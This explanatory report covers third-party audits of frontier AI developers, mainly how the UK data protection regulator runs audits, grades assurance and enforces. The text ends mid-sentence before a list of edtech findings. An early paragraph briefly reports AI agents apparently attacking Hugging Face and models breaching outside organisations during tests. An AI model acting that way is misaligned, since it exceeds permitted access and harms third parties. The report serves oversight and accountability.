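# Third-party audits of AI developers: voluntary models, graded ratings and enforcement

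## What an audit is, and what a grade can mean

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion. Accountants audit company accounts, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audits how public bodies and companies handle personal data. A growing number of people want something similar for frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company measures and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders struggle to check whether a company follows its framework, because the company keeps its unreleased models, incident reports and minutes of release decisions internal.

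The question became pressing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI concluded in an August report that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor. By then there were also state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, which the Center for Democracy and Technology surveys in *Proposals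 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But nobody has yet set a standard for what a rigorous audit of an AI developer involves, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging how far an organisation meets the criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants, gives a more detailed description in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), known as ISAE 3000. That standard covers checks on almost anything except past accounts, such as compliance with a law or a company's sustainability record. Together,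 the two documents give an audit six parts: an auditor, an audited organisation, a reader, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that no model will go on sale until a safety committee has approved it. That promise is the criterion. The evidence might be release logs, committee minutes and interviews with the engineers who shipped the models. The conclusion is the auditor's judgment of whether the company kept its promise. The reader might be an insurer, a regulator or a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

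The IAASB requires at least three parties: the auditor, the audited organisation and a reader. The auditor can be neither of the other two, and the audited organisation may be one of the readers but ordinarily not the only one. A consultant's private advice to management can be valuable, but it is not an audit under this definition, because its purpose is to help the company, not to give anyone else grounds for confidence in it.

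Without suitable criteria, IAASB warns, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. In its example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints a company resolves to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts the customers who buy again within three months, and the two could reach different verdicts on the same company. Extra work by the auditor does not fix this, because criteria that are unsuitable for a light check are also unsuitable for a thorough one. If an AI developer's own framework is vague or lenient, an auditor who checks the company only against that framework may have to report that all is well.

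Audit evidence varies in quantity and quality, and most of it is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor's conclusion can concern either the practice itself, which the auditor measures directly, or a statement the company publishes after measuring itself. A company might accurately report that it broke the law on several occasions. The IAASB allows the auditor to approve such a statement, but the auditor must still draw the reader's attention to the passage about the breaches. Readers of a favourable opinion therefore need to know whether it concerns the company's conduct or the company's statement about that conduct.

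### Evaluations, certificates and internal reviews

Three neighbouring activities often pass for audits.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as writing working code for a cyberattack or misleading its users. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They argue that testing one model is not enough, because a result can be correct about what the tester examined and still mislead about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A developer may keep tight control of its best-known product while its own staff use an internal version with far wider permissions, or it may loosen a content filter the week after the test. In the example of the safety committee, an evaluation could show that the model refuses dangerous requests, but not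 whether the committee ever met. An audit is broader than an evaluation, though auditors can use evaluations as evidence and in AI will usually have to.

Certification is also narrower than an audit. ISO describes it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An audit is work that can lead to a certificate, which typically gives a yes-or-no result, but it can also end with a list of weaknesses and recommended repairs and no certificate. Accountants distrust a badge issued without a report, as readers should. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who reports with a symbol must also provide a written report that readers can easily get.

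An internal review is an organisation's check on itself. ISO counts this as a first-party audit. Under ISO's fuller definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reprints in *Audit*, employees can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity they examine. This is a real but limited safeguard, because they still work for the company. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early so that a product can meet its launch date. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it. A third-party auditor is independent of both the organisation and its customers. It may be a private firm, a non-profit or, under ISO's definition, a government agency, so a regulator that inspects companies is also a third-party auditor.

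### Who audits, with whose consent, at whose expense

Any scheme for third-party audits has to settle three things, and the choices constrain each other less than one might expect.

In British data protection, audits are done mostly by the regulator's own staff. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, some for profit and some not, because they doubt that governments alone will have the technical expertise, the capacity and the speed. But a private auditor has no legal powers of its own and may need the company's goodwill to get the next contract.

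Audits also differ in whether the organisation can refuse them. Section 129 of the UK's Data Protection Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), lets the regulator, the ICO, assess an organisation's practice with that organisation's agreement, which makes the audit consensual. Section 146 lets the ICO compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice, though its guidance describes its audits as predominantly consensual. The power to compel matters when an organisation withholds evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a private auditor who cannot get enough evidence can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or resign where the law allows it. These responses warn readers who learn of them, but they don't give the auditor access to the missing evidence. Public audit bodies are often better placed because legislation commonly gives them a right of access.

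The last choice is who pays. The ICO audits organisations for free. Private auditors are usually paid by the company they audit, and the accountants' code of ethics lists the relative size of a client's fees as a possible threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and for the deeper kinds of audit they want funding from another source.

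These choices can be combined in any way. A regulator can offer a free audit that nobody has to accept. IAASB notes that regulators and bankers can also require an organisation to arrange an audit by someone else. That audit is compulsory, but the auditor may still be a private firm that the company pays. The term "independent audit" therefore does not show whether the company could have refused the audit, or whether it chose and paid the auditor.

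### Two kinds of grade

Many audits end in a grade, but auditors use the same vocabulary to grade two quite different things.

One kind of grade describes the audited organisation's controls, meaning the rules, procedures and checks it uses to limit its risks. The ICO uses four such ratings, from high to very limited assurance, and says a rating shows whether the organisation is managing the key risks of non-compliance effectively. The other kind of grade describes how much work the auditor did to reach a conclusion, and so how far a reader can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels of this kind for frontier developers. They point out that an auditor could, in principle, reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

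Four hypothetical audits of the developer with the safety committee show how the two can differ. In the deep audits, the auditors spend several months reading release records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. In the shallow audits, they spend three weeks on documents chosen by the company.

| Audit | What the auditors conclude | Grade of the controls | Grade of the audit's depth |
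|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | The committee examined and approved every release | High | High |
| Deep | Managers released three models without approval | Very limited | High |
| Shallow | The approval forms are all in order | High | Limited |
| Shallow | The company cannot produce the forms | Very limited | Limited |

A press release could accurately use "high assurance" to describe either audit, because the phrase can refer to how thorough an audit was or to how well the controls scored. The first sense fits the deep audit, in which the auditors found managers bypassing the committee. The second fits the shallow audit, in which they reviewed only tidy paperwork. Readers need both grades, one to know how closely the auditors looked and the other to know how they rated the controls.

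A shallow audit is also better at finding failures than at confirming compliance. Three weeks is ample time to notice that forms are missing, but much less adequate for establishing that existing forms describe what happened. Brundage and colleagues make a similar judgement about their lowest level, where auditors can catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents but will miss gaps between the documents and actual practice.

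The confusion will probably be worse in practice than in theory. Most of the sample findings in *Frontier AI Auditing* are favourable, because auditors and companies work together and companies get a chance to fix problems before anyone publishes. If real audits follow this pattern, most of the deep audits the public hears about will also report good controls, and readers will start to treat an audit's depth as a sign of merit.

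### "Limited" and "reasonable" assurance

Accountants have long graded the depth of their work, and much of the confusion over terminology starts with their terms. Under ISAE 3000, an audit of this kind gives either reasonable assurance or limited assurance. Both definitions rest on what IAASB calls engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, for example by analysing quarterly figures instead of monthly ones. The work must still be enough to raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount.

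Readers can tell the level of assurance from the wording of the conclusion. A reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." A limited-assurance conclusion is a double negative, in which the auditors report that "nothing has come to our attention" to make them believe the organisation has not complied. How much assurance this gives depends heavily on what the auditors examined. IAASB accepts that limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to almost reasonable assurance, so it expects a limited-assurance report to describe the auditor's procedures in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and rely on judgement. At either level, an auditor who finds a serious and pervasive misstatement can give an adverse conclusion.

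The same standard helps relate the two kinds of grade. In it, IAASB divides engagement risk into three components. Inherent risk is how prone the information is to error before any controls are applied. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent or correct an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. A grade of controls is, roughly, a judgement about control risk, which belongs to the organisation. A grade of depth concerns engagement risk as a whole, and detection risk is the only component that the auditor directly influences. A company with weak controls therefore needs more auditing than a well-run one before a reader can place the same confidence in the result. IAASB assigns no numbers to these risks and describes considering them as a matter of professional judgement.

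The ICO uses the accountants' terms differently, to grade the organisation's arrangements. "Reasonable assurance" means that the auditors found some scope for improvement, and "limited assurance" means that they found considerable scope. Limited assurance is therefore a poor mark from the ICO, although an accountant's limited-assurance report may contain no criticism of the company.

The regulator's published table of ratings is headed "Internal audit opinion", and internal auditors in Britain commonly grade controls in such terms. But CIPFA's *Internal Audit Engagement Opinions*, a comparison of practice across the British public sector by the public finance accountants' institute, found no common definition of the terms and no standard framework. Chartered IIA's *Assurance Definitions*, guidance from the internal auditors' professional body, reports the same problem. Its main scale has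 a separate entry, "no opinion", for cases in which the auditors did too little work to judge. But one of its sample scales uses "no assurance" both for controls that are ineffective and for controls whose effectiveness nobody could assess, so a board member who receives that grade cannot tell which is meant.

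## How the UK data protection regulator audits

An ICO audit involves a few days of interviews and testing, with weeks of paperwork before and after. The regulator's Assurance department does most of its audits with the organisation's agreement. The ICO describes the steps in a guide for organisations that build or use AI systems, and audits of other kinds of data processing follow much the same steps.

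### Choosing whom to audit

The ICO tries to audit the organisations whose failures would do the most harm. Its staff look at reported data breaches, complaints, press stories, whistleblower tips and earlier audit findings. They also consider how many people a failure would affect, how sensitive the data is and how much damage or distress would follow. The ICO sometimes approaches an organisation because it expects to learn something useful there.

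Organisations can also volunteer for an audit, but the ICO applies the same risk assessment to them and accepts them only when it has the staff. A careful company with little sensitive data may therefore struggle to get one. Because the audited group mixes risky organisations with volunteers, it is not a representative sample of British organisations, and its average rating would be a poor guide to the rest.

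### From the first meeting to the last

Suppose the ICO picks a company whose software ranks job applicants, and the company agrees to an audit. The two sides meet to go through a draft letter of engagement and settle the dates and scope areas. Each scope area is a subject, such as governance or security, that will get its own findings and rating. The company has a say in the scope, but the auditors will already have asked ICO colleagues about complaints and other known problems. The ICO sends the formal letter within a few days of the meeting.

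The auditors then ask for documents, such as privacy notices, technical specifications, contracts, risk registers and data protection impact assessments (written analyses of the risks that data processing creates for people). They can use these to judge whether the company has designed sensible rules, but not whether anyone follows them.

To find that out, the auditors spend three to five days interviewing staff, by video or in person, and watching them work. They look at examples of real processing inside the AI system and test controls where appropriate. The ICO's undated general page on audits allows no more than three days on site, so the longer figure may reflect the extra complexity of AI or a later practice.

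The ICO's auditors have no standard questionnaire. The ICO (2025) said in response to a freedom of information request that they write their questions after reviewing the evidence and choosing which controls to examine. A company can still prepare using the ICO's self-audit framework, which has nine toolkits, including one on AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog launches data protection audit framework to help organisations improve compliance*.

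The company draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors, who speak mainly to key staff and subject experts. This is efficient because the people who run a system can usually explain it best, but it also gives a company with something to hide some influence over whom the auditors meet. At the end of each day, the auditors raise any concerns with their contact so that the company can look for further evidence while they are still there. They present their major concerns again at a closing meeting.

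### The report, the action plan and the follow-up

A draft report typically follows within 10 to 15 working days. For each weakness, the auditors describe the risk, recommend a fix and assign it a priority. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, a template for these reports, has four priority levels. An urgent recommendation addresses a clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law, and a high-priority one needs attention at the earliest opportunity. Medium-priority work can take longer, often because some protection already exists, and low-priority work refines controls already in place.

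In a consensual audit, the company must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation. It also completes an action plan that sets out how, when and by whom the work will be done. The ICO makes the final decision on what the final report contains, then issues it and publishes an executive summary.

The ICO carries out a follow-up review about six months after the audit, according to its general page. Without this review, the regulator would have only the company's word that it had made the recommended changes. But a company can release new versions of its software in six months, and a review of old recommendations may not reveal new weaknesses.

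### The four ratings

The ICO rates each scope area separately, on a scale that its general page defines roughly as follows.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| High assurance | Procedures are in place and are delivering compliance. There is only limited room for improvement, and the auditors do not expect significant further action to be necessary. |
| Reasonable assurance | The auditors have a reasonable degree of confidence in the procedures and see some room to reduce the risk of non-compliance. |
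| Limited assurance | The auditors have only limited confidence in the procedures and see considerable room to reduce that risk. |
| Very limited assurance | There is a substantial risk that the organisation will not achieve compliance, and it must improve its controls immediately. |

No numerical threshold separates "some" room for improvement from "considerable" room, so auditors use their judgement to choose between the middle ratings. The bottom rating is easier to distinguish because only its definition includes a need for immediate action.

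The recruitment company might receive high assurance for staff training and very limited assurance for security. An average of the two would hide the security rating, which matters most to an applicant whose CV is in the database. The executive summary includes an overall audit opinion, but readers need the separate ratings to make sense of it.

Comparing companies' ratings is also risky, because the auditors choose different scope areas and controls for each organisation. The disclaimer in the ICO's report template warns readers not to compare one report with another. If one company has high assurance for governance and another has only reasonable assurance, the auditors may have examined different controls at each.

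### What an AI audit covers

The ICO's AI guide is for organisations that design their own AI systems, adapt someone else's or buy AI as a service. Auditors tailor the controls to the organisation's role, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool cannot answer for every choice the developer made. The guide lists but does not define 13 possible scope areas, which fall into roughly three groups.

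| Main concern | Scope areas |
|---|---|
| How the organisation manages itself | Governance; contracts and third parties; training; data protection risk management |
| How someone built the model | Trade-offs; statistical accuracy; discrimination and bias; data minimisation |
| How the organisation runs the system, and in part how someone built it | Lawful basis; security and integrity; transparency; individual rights; human review |

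"Training" in this list almost certainly means teaching staff about data protection, as it does in the ICO's other audits, rather than training a model on data.

The four areas in the middle row come closest to an inspection of the model itself. Statistical accuracy concerns how often the system's outputs are right, and discrimination and bias concerns whether it treats some groups worse than others. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than is necessary for the purpose. These aims can conflict, and the company would have to justify any trade-off to the auditors. For example, the recruitment company might make its rankings more accurate by collecting more data about each applicant, but this would reduce their privacy.

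The audit also covers change management. The template's sample controls include a documented process for releasing new versions of an AI system and a way of telling everyone involved about a change so that they can reassess its effect on privacy. These controls matter because an audit describes a system at one point in time, and its findings will soon be out of date if the company has no reliable process for handling updates.

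All 13 subjects concern personal data. The auditors check whether the organisation uses it fairly, lawfully and openly, and keeps it secure. A company could therefore do well on every subject even if it sells a model that helps criminals write malware.

### What a few days can establish

The ICO acknowledges in the AI guide that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive" when an organisation or AI system processes a substantial volume of personal data. According to the template's disclaimer, a report covers only the matters that came to the auditors' attention and is not necessarily a complete list of what needs improving.

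That wording resembles an accountant's limited-assurance conclusion, although the ICO does not claim to follow the accountants' standard. The ICO also has no second scale for how deeply its auditors looked. A "high assurance" rating is best read as meaning that trained auditors found little wrong in a short check, which is useful to know but far from a guarantee.

All of the ICO's auditors take internal audit training when they join, and they may go on to qualify as lead auditors in information security. Their previous work ranges from banking and policing to IT and financial audit. This background suits a review of policies, records and access rights. It is much less certain that it is enough to challenge an AI developer's own measurements of bias or accuracy, and the ICO does not list machine learning among the team's skills.

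### What consent buys

A consensual audit is worthwhile for most organisations because it is free, apart from staff time, and gives them practical advice from the regulator that enforces the law. The ICO publishes an executive summary covering the background, the overall opinion, good practice and the areas that need improvement, but not the detailed findings. According to the ICO's general page on audits, the summary stays on its website for one year. Section 132 of the Data Protection Act requires ICO staff to keep the information they receive confidential.

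These terms encourage organisations to be frank. An engineer is more likely to show an auditor a badly kept log if it will not be made public. But the public sees less as a result, and an outsider who reads only the summary cannot check how the auditors got from the evidence to a rating.

An organisation that consents to an audit can still face enforcement action. The ICO describes audits as educational and expects to use its enforcement powers only rarely, when auditors find serious non-compliance. If they find a data breach that the organisation should have reported, they explain what it must do and how the ICO will proceed. The ICO's draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025) lists its own audits among the sources of possible investigations. The risk is probably small for an organisation that cooperates and fixes what the auditors find.

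### When the ICO compels an audit

The legal test in a consensual audit is whether the organisation follows good practice (*Part 5 The Information Commissioner*), while in a compulsory audit, carried out under an assessment notice, it is whether the organisation obeys data protection law. Good practice can include sensible precautions that no statute requires, which matters when the ICO wants to enforce a recommendation.

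Refusing a voluntary visit is one of several things that can lead to an assessment notice. Under the draft guidance, the ICO is also more likely to issue one if the organisation failed to answer an earlier demand for information, if the regulator suspects a serious breach, or if it doubts that the organisation has obeyed a previous order. It may also issue one because a system is complex and auditors need to see the equipment or watch the processing. The ICO may send notices to several companies that do similar things to treat them consistently. It can issue a notice without having opened an investigation, but it typically asks for cooperation first unless the matter is urgent or serious.

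The ICO can make an audit compulsory even after an organisation has agreed to a voluntary one. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, an undated handbook for its staff, includes a case in which an organisation had already agreed to a consensual audit. The ICO still issued a notice because it had evidence of high risks in the organisation's processing and many people's data was involved.

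A compulsory audit usually starts with a referral from another ICO team, such as the one that handles complaints. That team must set out the risks and the evidence for them, partly because the ICO may need to defend the notice before a tribunal. Managers in the Assurance department aim to answer within two weeks. If the evidence is too weak, they can suggest a consensual audit instead.

Under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), the notice can require an organisation to let ICO staff into its premises, show them documents and equipment, supply copies and explain what they are looking at. Staff can also watch personal data being processed. The organisation must make people available for interview, but only those willing to talk.

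The organisation normally has at least 28 days before it must comply. It can appeal to a tribunal during that time, which suspends that duty until the tribunal decides or the organisation withdraws the appeal. The appeal process protects organisations from arbitrary demands, but it could delay an audit for a long time.

If the ICO explains why a request is urgent, it can demand compliance after seven days, and an appeal then no longer suspends the duty to comply. If it also has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the law or an offence, it can give less than seven days' notice, or none, unless the premises are someone's home. An organisation that receives an urgent notice can ask a court to remove its urgent status or change the deadline.

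Other limits are permanent. Under sections 147 and 148 of the Act, in *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), the ICO cannot use an assessment notice to obtain certain confidential legal advice about data protection, or issue one about processing for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. Intelligence bodies are exempt. It is a criminal offence to conceal, destroy or falsify material to keep it from the ICO after receiving a notice. If an organisation refuses to comply, the ICO can ask a court for a warrant, impose a fine, or do both.

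The notice for a compulsory audit also limits what auditors can see. According to the manual, they should list in it every document, scope area and group of staff they need, because the organisation can refuse access to anything they leave out. They therefore have to anticipate much more before they arrive than in a consensual audit, where a surprising answer in an interview can lead to a request for another file.

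### How a compulsory audit ends

On site, a compulsory audit looks similar to a consensual one, but companies may bring lawyers or note-takers to interviews, and the auditors' notes can become evidence before a tribunal. The manual tells auditors not to predict whether the ICO will take action, because a careless remark could create what lawyers call a legitimate expectation, which the company might later use to challenge the ICO's decision in court.

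The organisation still checks the draft report for factual errors. But if the ICO issues an action plan, it may remove the column where the organisation can accept or reject each recommendation, especially when enforcement is possible. Before the final report goes out, a senior official chooses one of three outcomes.

If the ICO finds only minor breaches in a compulsory audit, it arranges a standard follow-up. Staff then consider whether they needed to compel the audit, so that they can choose cases better in future.

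When the breaches are serious but the organisation accepts every recommendation and shows that it is willing to fix every breach, the ICO can offer what it calls voluntary compliance. The organisation regularly sends evidence of progress, and for each recommendation the auditors either confirm that the work is complete or explain why the evidence is not good enough. Monitoring begins as soon as the two sides agree, rather than about six months later, and the ICO can still take enforcement action if progress stalls.

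If the organisation fundamentally disagrees with the findings and the ICO remains confident in them, the ICO can begin enforcement. It holds back the executive summary while it prepares a preliminary notice, which can take weeks or months, so the public may wait longest to hear about some of the audits with the worst findings.

Even then, the ICO cannot enforce everything its auditors recommend. Under the manual, it can take formal action only on recommendations that reveal a direct breach of the law, not those that propose a good-practice control. An organisation that rejects sensible but optional advice may receive a poor rating without facing a legal penalty.

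### Enforcement notices and fines

An enforcement notice is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The ICO can issue one when an organisation has broken specified parts of data protection law, including the duties to keep data secure and to respect people's rights over it. The ICO must consider whether the failure has caused, or is likely to cause, damage or distress, and can demand only what is appropriate for remedying the failure. Within those limits, it can ban an organisation from some or all processing of personal data, which could cost a company more than a fine if its product depends on that data. As with assessment notices, an appeal normally suspends the order, but in urgent cases the ICO can require action after 24 hours.

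The ICO can also fine organisations for breaking data protection law or disobeying an assessment notice. The maximum fine under the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European data protection regulation, is the higher of £17.5 million and 4% of global turnover, and for a large AI developer the percentage is the larger amount.

Companies have more reason to worry about these powers if the ICO uses them often. *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the regulator's annual report for 2025/26. The ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR that year, worth about £32.4 million in total, and two enforcement notices. Reddit's fine of £14.47 million and Capita's of £14 million made up nearly nine tenths of the total. Only 2% of the data breaches that organisations reported led to a formal investigation, and the ICO closed 91% with informal advice.

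Bishop and colleagues take the fines as evidence that the regulator "can bite where appropriate". That is fair for the largest cases, but the same figures suggest that organisations that cooperate after a mistake can usually expect advice rather than a fine. This gives companies a reason to take part in audits and fix what the auditors find, though those that expect leniency have less reason to hurry.

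### New powers to obtain reports and interviews

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the ICO's compulsory audit powers. The ICO can now use an assessment notice to make an organisation commission and pay for a report by an outside expert, whom the Act calls an approved person. Under section 98, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, the organisation nominates the expert and the ICO decides whether that person is suitable. If the ICO rejects the nominee or the organisation misses the deadline, the ICO chooses the expert itself. The organisation must give the expert all the help they reasonably require, and the ICO can fine it if it doesn't.

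The draft guidance says the ICO might want such a report when the subject is too technical for its own staff, the organisation's records are too poor to rely on, or an existing report is incomplete. The ICO considers a nominee's expertise, conflicts of interest, availability and cost. It typically expects to review the terms of appointment and to comment on drafts.

A private expert does the audit and the company pays for it, as in a commercial audit, but the company cannot refuse it or insist on its preferred auditor. The regulator can also specify what the report must contain. The expert may still have a conflict of interest, such as hoping for other work from the company, but these safeguards make it harder for the company to shop around for a favourable opinion.

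The same Act lets the ICO make some interviews compulsory. If it suspects that an organisation has broken the law or committed an offence, it can issue an interview notice requiring a current or former employee or manager to answer questions. Under the draft guidance, interviewees may bring a lawyer, who should not also act for the company. They do not have to incriminate themselves. The ICO can fine someone who refuses to comply, and knowingly giving a false answer on an important point is an offence. Because the power depends on suspicion, auditors cannot use it for a routine check of a company with a clean record.

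The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) confirms that both powers came into force on 5 February 2026. On the same date, the maximum fine under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which cover areas such as marketing calls and texts, rose from £500,000 to the UK GDPR level.

The ICO's October 2025 draft guidance on using the new powers is meant to replace the relevant parts of a 2018 policy. The final version was still awaited around the end of September 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The ICO’s Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026), so companies know what the law allows but not exactly how the regulator will apply it.

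### From one Commissioner to a board

The 2025 Act also changed who holds these powers. Until 30 September 2026, the Information Commissioner held them all personally, and staff acted on the Commissioner's behalf. The Information Commission then took over, with a board whose members share responsibility for decisions. The DCMS announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* describes the regulator's role and powers as unchanged. The regulator keeps the initials ICO, which now stand for the Information Commission's Office, according to Mondaq.

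The legal handover is complete, and section 146 now empowers the Commission to issue assessment notices. The leadership is less settled. The last Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation concluded that his conduct had fallen short of the standards expected of a public official. According to the ICO, the Commission started with an interim chief executive and no permanent chair, so the deputy chair, Maggie Carver, took on the chair's duties. In November the government appointed a barrister, Karon Monaghan, to review the regulator's culture, accountability and governance. The ICO (2026) expects her report in the first quarter of 2027.

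## What the regulator's audit records show

The ICO has published results from its audits for more than a decade. Organisations accept almost all of the auditors' recommendations, and by the follow-up review they have at least started on nearly all of those. The regulator collects these administrative data while running its audits and publishes them largely to account for its own work. They are good evidence of what the auditors did and found, but much weaker evidence that audits make anyone's data safer.

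### The first volunteers, 2010 to 2012

In October 2012 the ICO summarised 61 voluntary audits from the previous two and a half years. It had high assurance in 11 of the 16 private companies, but in only two of 11 central government departments, one of 15 NHS bodies and one of 19 local authorities. In its press release, which the blogger Dissent (2012) reproduced in *UK*, the ICO credited the private sector with leading the way.

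In the same press release, Louise Byers, then the ICO's head of good practice, said that relatively few companies were agreeing to an audit. A company that expected a bad result could refuse, so the 16 that agreed may have been unusually confident. Dissent wondered how far this had skewed the results, and added that another commentator, Jon Baines, thought the press release irresponsible.

Public bodies also volunteered for audits, but they may have had different reasons for agreeing. If councils found it harder than companies to refuse, the ICO would have audited a larger share of the weak councils than of the weak companies. That could explain some or even all of the gap between the sectors. Byers used the poor results to argue for compulsory audits of the NHS and local government. This was reasonable, but the ICO knew least about the companies that had refused audits.

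### A full year of ratings

The most detailed annual record covers 2022/23, when the ICO completed 71 audits, 48% more than the year before, and 25 follow-up reviews. Auditors spent over 1,280 hours on interviews, about 18 per audit. Twenty-two of the audits were in the health sector, mostly of Scottish health boards, and 12 were in criminal justice. Another 11 were in the private sector, mainly to check compliance with the Age Appropriate Design Code, the ICO's rules for online services that children are likely to use.

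The ICO published 59 ratings for the year. Each one is for a single scope area, so an organisation can appear several times.

| Sector | High | Reasonable | Limited | Very limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Scottish public sector | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Criminal justice | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Police forces | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Education | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Charity | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
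| Private sector | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 33 | 12 | 2 |

About three quarters of the ratings were high or reasonable. The auditors were evidently willing to give poor ratings, including to police forces, but the numbers outside health are very small. The ICO counted only one education audit that year, so all four education ratings, including both of the lowest ratings, probably describe one organisation.

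Private companies received three ratings, none of them high. Three ratings are too few to compare with the 11 out of 16 a decade earlier, and the earlier figures were for whole organisations, so the difference does not show that companies got worse. The ICO also left some bespoke audits outside its standard ratings. As a result, the table has very little on the kind of organisation that most resembles an AI developer.

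The auditors made over 1,500 recommendations, roughly 21 per audit, and organisations accepted more than 99% of them at least in part. At follow-up, organisations had carried out or begun 96% of the accepted recommendations. The most common recommendations in consensual audits concerned records of how the organisation uses data, risk assessments, privacy notices, reporting lines, staff training and contracts with suppliers. Most of these involve writing something down or assigning a responsibility, which is easier to agree to than withdrawing a product.

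### What "completed or in progress" conceals

By 2025/26 the ICO was doing fewer audits (54) and more follow-ups (31). The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) records over 1,200 recommendations for the year. Organisations accepted 99% at least in part, and at follow-up they had completed or were working on 99%.

The figures for the last quarter of that year, January to March 2026, are more informative because the ICO separates finished work from unfinished. Its auditors carried out 11 follow-ups covering 359 accepted recommendations. The organisations had completed 203 of these (57%) and were still working on the other 156. The ICO combines the two groups when it reports that 100% were completed or in progress.

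The ICO's target is for organisations to accept 90% of its recommendations and to have completed or be acting on 80% of those they accept. An organisation can meet the second target without completing any recommendations, because those in progress count. The quarterly report does not break down assurance ratings, so readers cannot use it to tell whether controls were better than in 2022/23.

Work can stay in progress for years. The ICO audited the Department for Education in February and March 2020, according to the department's *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary*. In its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary 2025 update* (2025), officials were still announcing that they would now close a governance action. A large department with old systems may well need years to map all its data, but readers cannot tell how long people remained exposed from a statistic that counts a plan in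 its first week the same as a finished repair.

### The recruitment-tool audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for hiring. Some tools searched databases for likely candidates, some scored CVs, and others assessed people through games or video interviews. The audits were consensual and covered the same ten areas at each company, including accuracy and bias, human review, and the use of personal data to train AI. They excluded generative AI and biometric techniques such as reading emotions from a face.

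The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that many providers monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and tried to improve them, but that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Several providers also guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test their tools for bias. The ICO judged that the guesses were not accurate enough for this purpose, so a tool could pass its provider's test and still be biased.

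One provider had launched its tool without formally testing its accuracy, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The auditors took into account that the tool gave recruiters only indicative grades in limited areas, but warned that this standard would not usually be lawful for a tool that made decisions without human involvement.

A company that the report calls Organisation A collected profiles from job networking sites and data vendors. It promised in its privacy notice to keep each profile for only one year. But it restarted that period whenever new information arrived, so it kept most of the database indefinitely, and someone who read only the privacy notice would have found nothing wrong.

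The ICO does not list running the tools on test applicants among the auditors' main methods, so the findings about accuracy and bias seem to depend mostly on the companies' own measurements. The auditors could spot a missing or badly designed test from the companies' records, but they would have found it much harder to spot a wrong result from a plausible test.

The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes across all the companies. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO followed up only with certain organisations, where significant risks or breaches were outstanding, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations.

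The press announcement, as it appears in Ethical Marketing News' *ICO intervention into AI recruitment tools leads to better data protection*, says the ICO followed up with "the organisations" and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. But a few lines later, it quotes one of the audited companies as saying it is still working on them. The full report is more cautious and probably closer to the truth.

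### The education-technology audits

In 2024 and 2025 the ICO ran a larger programme, also voluntary, with 28 companies that supply software to schools. Their products include pupil databases, safeguarding tools and homework apps. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) came out in June 2026, and the failure rates are strikingly high. Leiu, in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a law firm's summary, gives these among others:

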